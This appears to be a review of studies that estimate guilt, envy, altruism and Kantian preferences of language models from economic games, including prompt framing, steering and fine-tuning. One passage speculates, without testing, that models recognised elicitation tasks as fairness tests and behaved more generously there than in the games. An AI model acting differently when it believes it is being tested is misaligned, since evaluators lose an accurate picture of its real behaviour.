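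Some models' offers changed greatly with the point of view in the prompt. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1% when it was advising the player, 16% when the prompt addressed it as the player, and 44% when the prompt described a "Player A" and told the model to take that role. Some models also seem to have confused the task with the ultimatum game. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40% was partly that people commonly accept such offers, although a refusal would not have reduced its payoff.

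Cook and colleagues fitted the Fehr-Schmidt function to these offers with a logit choice rule. Guilt (β) was between 1.5 and 3.7 for every model except Llama 4 Maverick, where it was 0.17. Envy (α) was between 1.1 and 3.3. Nunnari and Pozzi's averages for people are 0.33 for guilt and 0.47 for envy. Gemma 3 has no estimate because its offers never varied. Cook and colleagues' paper swaps the two letters and reports the estimates as logarithms.

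However, offers from a fixed sum can't determine all three parameters. If the model offers a share p of the pot, its utility is

(1 − β) + (2β − 1)·p when p is below one half

(1 + α) − (1 + 2α)·p when p is above one half

Logit choices therefore depend only on λ(2β − 1) and λ(1 + 2α), and these two values can't determine λ, α and β separately. The estimates for Mistral v0.3 are β = 1.81 and α = 1.66, but multiplying λ by four and setting β = 0.83 and α = 0.04 gives the same probability of every offer. So these data can't show whether this model is more or less envious than people.

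The finding about guilt is firmer. If envy isn't negative, the estimates imply a guilt parameter (β) of at least 0.70, about twice the human average, for every fitted model except Maverick.

Cook and colleagues then disguised the game as currency trading. A trader can offer a buyer a discount on a position worth $100,000, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The payoff structure stayed the same, but offers generally moved towards zero, and those of both Llama 4 models fell to zero.

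They also steered some models by changing their internal activity. They ran pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, one describing a "rationally optimizing agent" and the other a "fair and equitable agent", and recorded the difference in internal activity. Adding a multiple of that difference while a model played the dictator game moved its offers towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards an even split. At extreme strengths this worked even on Gemma 3. Describing a fictional person for the model to imitate had much less effect. Sixty such personas explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but no more than 6% in any other model's.

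### Offers above half

In an ultimatum game, a refusal costs the proposer money. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models propose how to split amounts from $10 to $10,000 and state the lowest share they would accept. The models either played for themselves or advised a person, and the opponent was either a person or another AI.

| | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share, on average |
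|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

These averages combine conditions in which the models behaved very differently. With the stake and the opponent held constant, Llama 3.3 offered about 72 percentage points less when it advised a person than when it played for itself. Llama 3.2 mostly required at least half, but accepted much less when it played for itself against another AI. Applying the formula α = s/(1 − 2s) to its average minimum of 36% gives an envy of about 1.3, which describes neither kind of response.

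Araujo and Uhlig call offers above half "altruistic" and suspect that training models to be helpful causes them, but didn't test this. Inequity aversion doesn't explain these offers, since a proposer who gives away more than half ends up with less than the responder. The models' stated reasons mostly concern the risk of rejection. Mistral advised one proposer to keep $1 of $10 and offer $9 so that the responder would accept. For a selfish proposer, that beats an even split only if the responder is less than a fifth as likely to accept $5 as $9. The offer alone therefore doesn't show whether the cause was altruism, a very odd belief about what the responder would accept, or bad arithmetic.

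*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) estimated both Fehr-Schmidt parameters from ultimatum games played by an older model, Gemma-7B. It reports an envy parameter (α) of 0.45 and a guilt parameter of 0.54, but also that the model accepted practically any positive offer. A responder who accepts 1 from a pot of 10 has an α of at most 1/8, so the estimate of 0.45 probably comes from using whole-number offers in pots as small as 2. The guilt parameter was estimated from average offers, which both guilt and fear of rejection would raise.

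### Guilt, envy and a Kantian term

Asking players what they expect removes some of this ambiguity. In a 2024 study by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger, 112 people played prisoner's dilemmas with a first and a second mover, trust games and small ultimatum games. Each type of game had six sets of payoffs, and people stated their moves in both roles and their beliefs about others. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026), Lu, Dhanda and colleagues gave the same 18 games to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in 50 separate sessions.

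The utility function has Fehr-Schmidt envy and guilt plus a Kantian term. A player puts weight 1 − κ on the money they expect given their beliefs about the other player, and weight κ on the money they would earn if the other player used the same strategy as they do.

In the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma from the first section (12, 7, 4 and 0), a Kantian who expects cooperation gets 7 from cooperating. Defecting is worth 12(1 − κ) + 4κ, because each player gets only 4 if both defect. Cooperating is better if κ is above 5/8. Unlike an altruist, a Kantian gives no weight to the partner's payoff.

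The next table shows how often second movers returned cooperation. Without a Kantian term, returning cooperation requires a guilt parameter of at least (T − R)/(T − S). The last two columns show versions of GPT-4o that Lu and colleagues trained further.

| T, R, P, S | Guilt needed | People | GPT-4o | Trained to be selfish | Trained to be Kantian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 45, 15, 10 | 0.56 | 15% | 90% | 0% | 32% |
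| 90, 55, 20, 10 | 0.44 | 20% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 90, 65, 25, 10 | 0.31 | 31% | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| 80, 65, 25, 20 | 0.25 | 29% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 90, 75, 30, 10 | 0.19 | 40% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 80, 75, 30, 20 | 0.08 | 50% | 98% | 0% | 100% |

People cooperated more when doing so meant giving up less of their own payoff, while GPT-4o cooperated almost every time. Anyone with a guilt parameter above 0.56 would cooperate in all six games, so GPT-4o's choices imply a high value but give little information about how high. A fixed rule of returning cooperation regardless of the payoff given up would produce much the same data. GPT-4o also predicted that only 67% of others would return cooperation, although it did so itself 98% of the time.

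| | Guilt | Envy | Kantian weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Trained to be selfish | 0.22 | −0.03 | 0.17 |
| Trained to be Kantian | 0.44 | −0.01 | 0.41 |

Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, give different figures for GPT-4o from a 2025 version of the study: guilt of 0.67, envy of 0.18 and a Kantian weight indistinguishable from zero. Guilt is high in both versions, but the envy estimate fell by about four fifths between them, so it deserves little confidence.

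### What fine-tuning changed

GPT-4o still cooperated at high rates when told to be self-interested, and also when told to weigh what would happen if everyone acted alike. Lu and colleagues therefore turned to fine-tuning, which changes a model by training it on further examples. For each of two versions of the model, they generated 400 prisoner's dilemmas, calculated the best moves under a chosen utility function, and trained the model on those moves and the reasoning behind them. The utility function was purely selfish for one version, while for the other it had κ = 0.5 and no envy or guilt.

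Behaviour changed a great deal. In the table's first game, two players who both cooperate as first movers and defect as second movers average 50 points across the two roles, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation. A Kantian should therefore defect after the first mover cooperates, and the model trained to be Kantian usually did. In the second game it always cooperated, although its utility function and stated beliefs favoured defecting.

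Lu and colleagues chose the utility functions, so the estimates have known targets. The selfish version should have zeros in all three columns, but its estimated guilt is 0.22 and its Kantian weight is 0.17. The Kantian version's estimated Kantian weight is 0.41, close to the target of 0.5, but its estimated guilt is 0.44 when it should be zero.

At least part of the miss comes from the training, which taught the selfish version to defect on cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma but did not make it selfish in general. In other games, it returned trust 55% of the time and rejected every offer of 15 points, although rejecting left it with only 10. The estimation may also contribute, since Lu and colleagues suggest that κ is hard to identify when a player expects others to behave as it does.

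### The same models in elicitation tasks and in games

Abels and colleagues fitted one utility function to both kinds of evidence, using three open models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models played three social dilemmas for up to five rounds, with ten new tokens in each round. The first was a public goods game. In the second, both players risked losing part of what they had kept if their joint contribution fell below a threshold. In the third, they drew on a shared resource that could collapse. Moves also affected an environmental score, which the prompt showed separately from the money.

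With X for the model's total payoff, Y for the partner's and E for the environmental score, utility is

U = m·[(1 − a)·X + a·Y] − q·|X − Y| + e·E

The altruism share a runs from 0 (only the model's own money counts) to 1 (only the partner's counts). The parameter q is positive for a dislike of inequality and negative for a liking for it. Abels and colleagues also estimated the planning and precision parameters described in the first section, a tendency to repeat the last move, and a rate of purely random choices.

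The partner was a program, and the prompt stated its rule, such as copying the model's last move. The model therefore did not have to guess what the partner would do, so if it applied the rule correctly, its beliefs about the partner cannot explain its choices.

With no instructions about what to value, all three models had an altruism share of about one half in the 15 elicitation tasks but close to zero in every game. The environment also mattered much less in the games. Inequality had a weight near zero in both settings.

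To illustrate the gap in altruism, suppose a contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. The contributor loses 0.4 per token and the partner gains 0.8, so a player who values both payoffs equally contributes everything, while a player with a = 0 counts only the loss and contributes nothing.

The gap persisted in the last round, when there were no future moves to consider, so poor planning can't explain it. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves in that round than the elicitation estimates predicted. Perhaps the models recognised the elicitation tasks as tests of fairness, as Phi 4 seems to have recognised a bargaining experiment, but Abels and colleagues didn't test this.

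They also gave the models 24 personas, each describing in words how much to care about the model's own money, the partner's money, equality and the environment. For the 23 with a defined target, the correlation between intended and estimated weights was 0.92 in the threshold game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the resource game and 0.83 in the elicitation tasks.

These correlations are high partly because many of the personas were extreme. Personas with intended altruism shares of 0 and 1 had average estimated shares of 0.05 and 0.93. But estimates for intended money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 averaged 0.47 and 0.48, so they barely distinguished the two levels. One persona that cared only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.98 in the threshold game and 0.42 in the resource game.

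### Why the estimates disagree

Differences between the utility functions explain part of the disagreement about inequality. Lu and colleagues' function has no altruism term, so a model that returns cooperation can only be scored as guilty or Kantian. Abels and colleagues' function can count the same behaviour as altruism. For a player who is ahead, an altruism share of 0.5 with no concern for inequality equals a Fehr-Schmidt guilt of 0.5. GPT-4o's guilt of 0.61 and the elicited altruism of the three open models are therefore similar findings under different names, at least for players who are ahead.

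The dictator game also makes a weak dislike of inequality look strong. A player who values both payoffs equally is indifferent between all divisions of a fixed sum, so even a slight dislike of inequality makes an equal split the best choice. The Fehr-Schmidt function has no altruism term, so it can explain an equal split only with a guilt parameter above 0.5. Cook and colleagues' models could therefore have preferences much like those Abels and colleagues found in their elicitation tasks, plus a small concern for equality.

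GPT-4o's cooperation doesn't fit the near-zero altruism that Abels and colleagues found in games. Differences between the models probably explain part of this. Given the same prompts as GPT-4o, the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated, though they accepted ultimatum offers. But newer or larger models aren't consistently more selfish. Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, tested eight older models and found that self-interest fell with capability among the GPT and Mistral models but rose among the LLaMA models.

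The prompt also affects the models' choices, as the currency-trading version and Llama 3.3's 72-point change show. Abels and colleagues used a single wording for each game and each persona, so their estimates may also depend on those wordings.

### Are these parameters preferences?

A sceptic can argue that such parameters only summarise how a model responds to a prompt. Cook and colleagues themselves write that language models don't want anything, and Lu and colleagues call their estimates "pseudo-true values", the values that best fit the choices given a function that may be wrong. The objection applies whether or not models have desires. If rewording a game without changing its payoffs moves offers from half to zero, a β estimated from one wording reflects that wording as much as the model.

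Chen and colleagues accept that a few parameters can summarise any set of choices, but reply that the test is whether those parameters predict behaviour beyond the games used to estimate them. This is a reasonable standard, because economists also use "preference" for a stable ranking that predicts a person's choices, without claiming to know what the person feels. People don't easily meet this standard either, since their guilt was only weakly linked to their moves in other games.

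Their evidence is less direct than the test they propose. They report that the fine-tuned versions behaved differently in tasks outside their training. For example, when two copies repeatedly set prices as competitors, the Kantian version resisted stable collusion, while the original GPT-4o drifted towards the monopoly price. But nobody used the estimated guilt, envy and κ to predict those prices.

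Abels and colleagues tested this more directly. The elicitation tasks predicted play poorly, but models of behaviour fitted to one game did better. Without refitting, they usually predicted moves in another game at least as accurately as a benchmark that was given the persona's intended preferences and always chose the best move for them. They did modestly worse than the benchmark when predicting Qwen's moves in the resource game, and when predicting Muse's moves in the public goods game from its play in the resource game. Models fitted to the threshold game gave the best predictions for both of the other games.

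Part of this success may come from the personas. The prompts for both games included the same description of what to value, so a model that followed it would look consistent. Following the description can't be the whole explanation, because models also departed from the instructions in some of the same ways across games. For inequality, estimates from two games usually agreed more closely with each other than with the intended weights.

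The transfer results cover only the 23 personas with defined targets, so they don't show whether a model without persona instructions has preferences that carry over between games. A stronger test would estimate the model's preferences from several wordings of one game and use them to predict its moves in another. These predictions would have to beat predictions based on the average model's behavior, because otherwise they might reflect only what most language models do.
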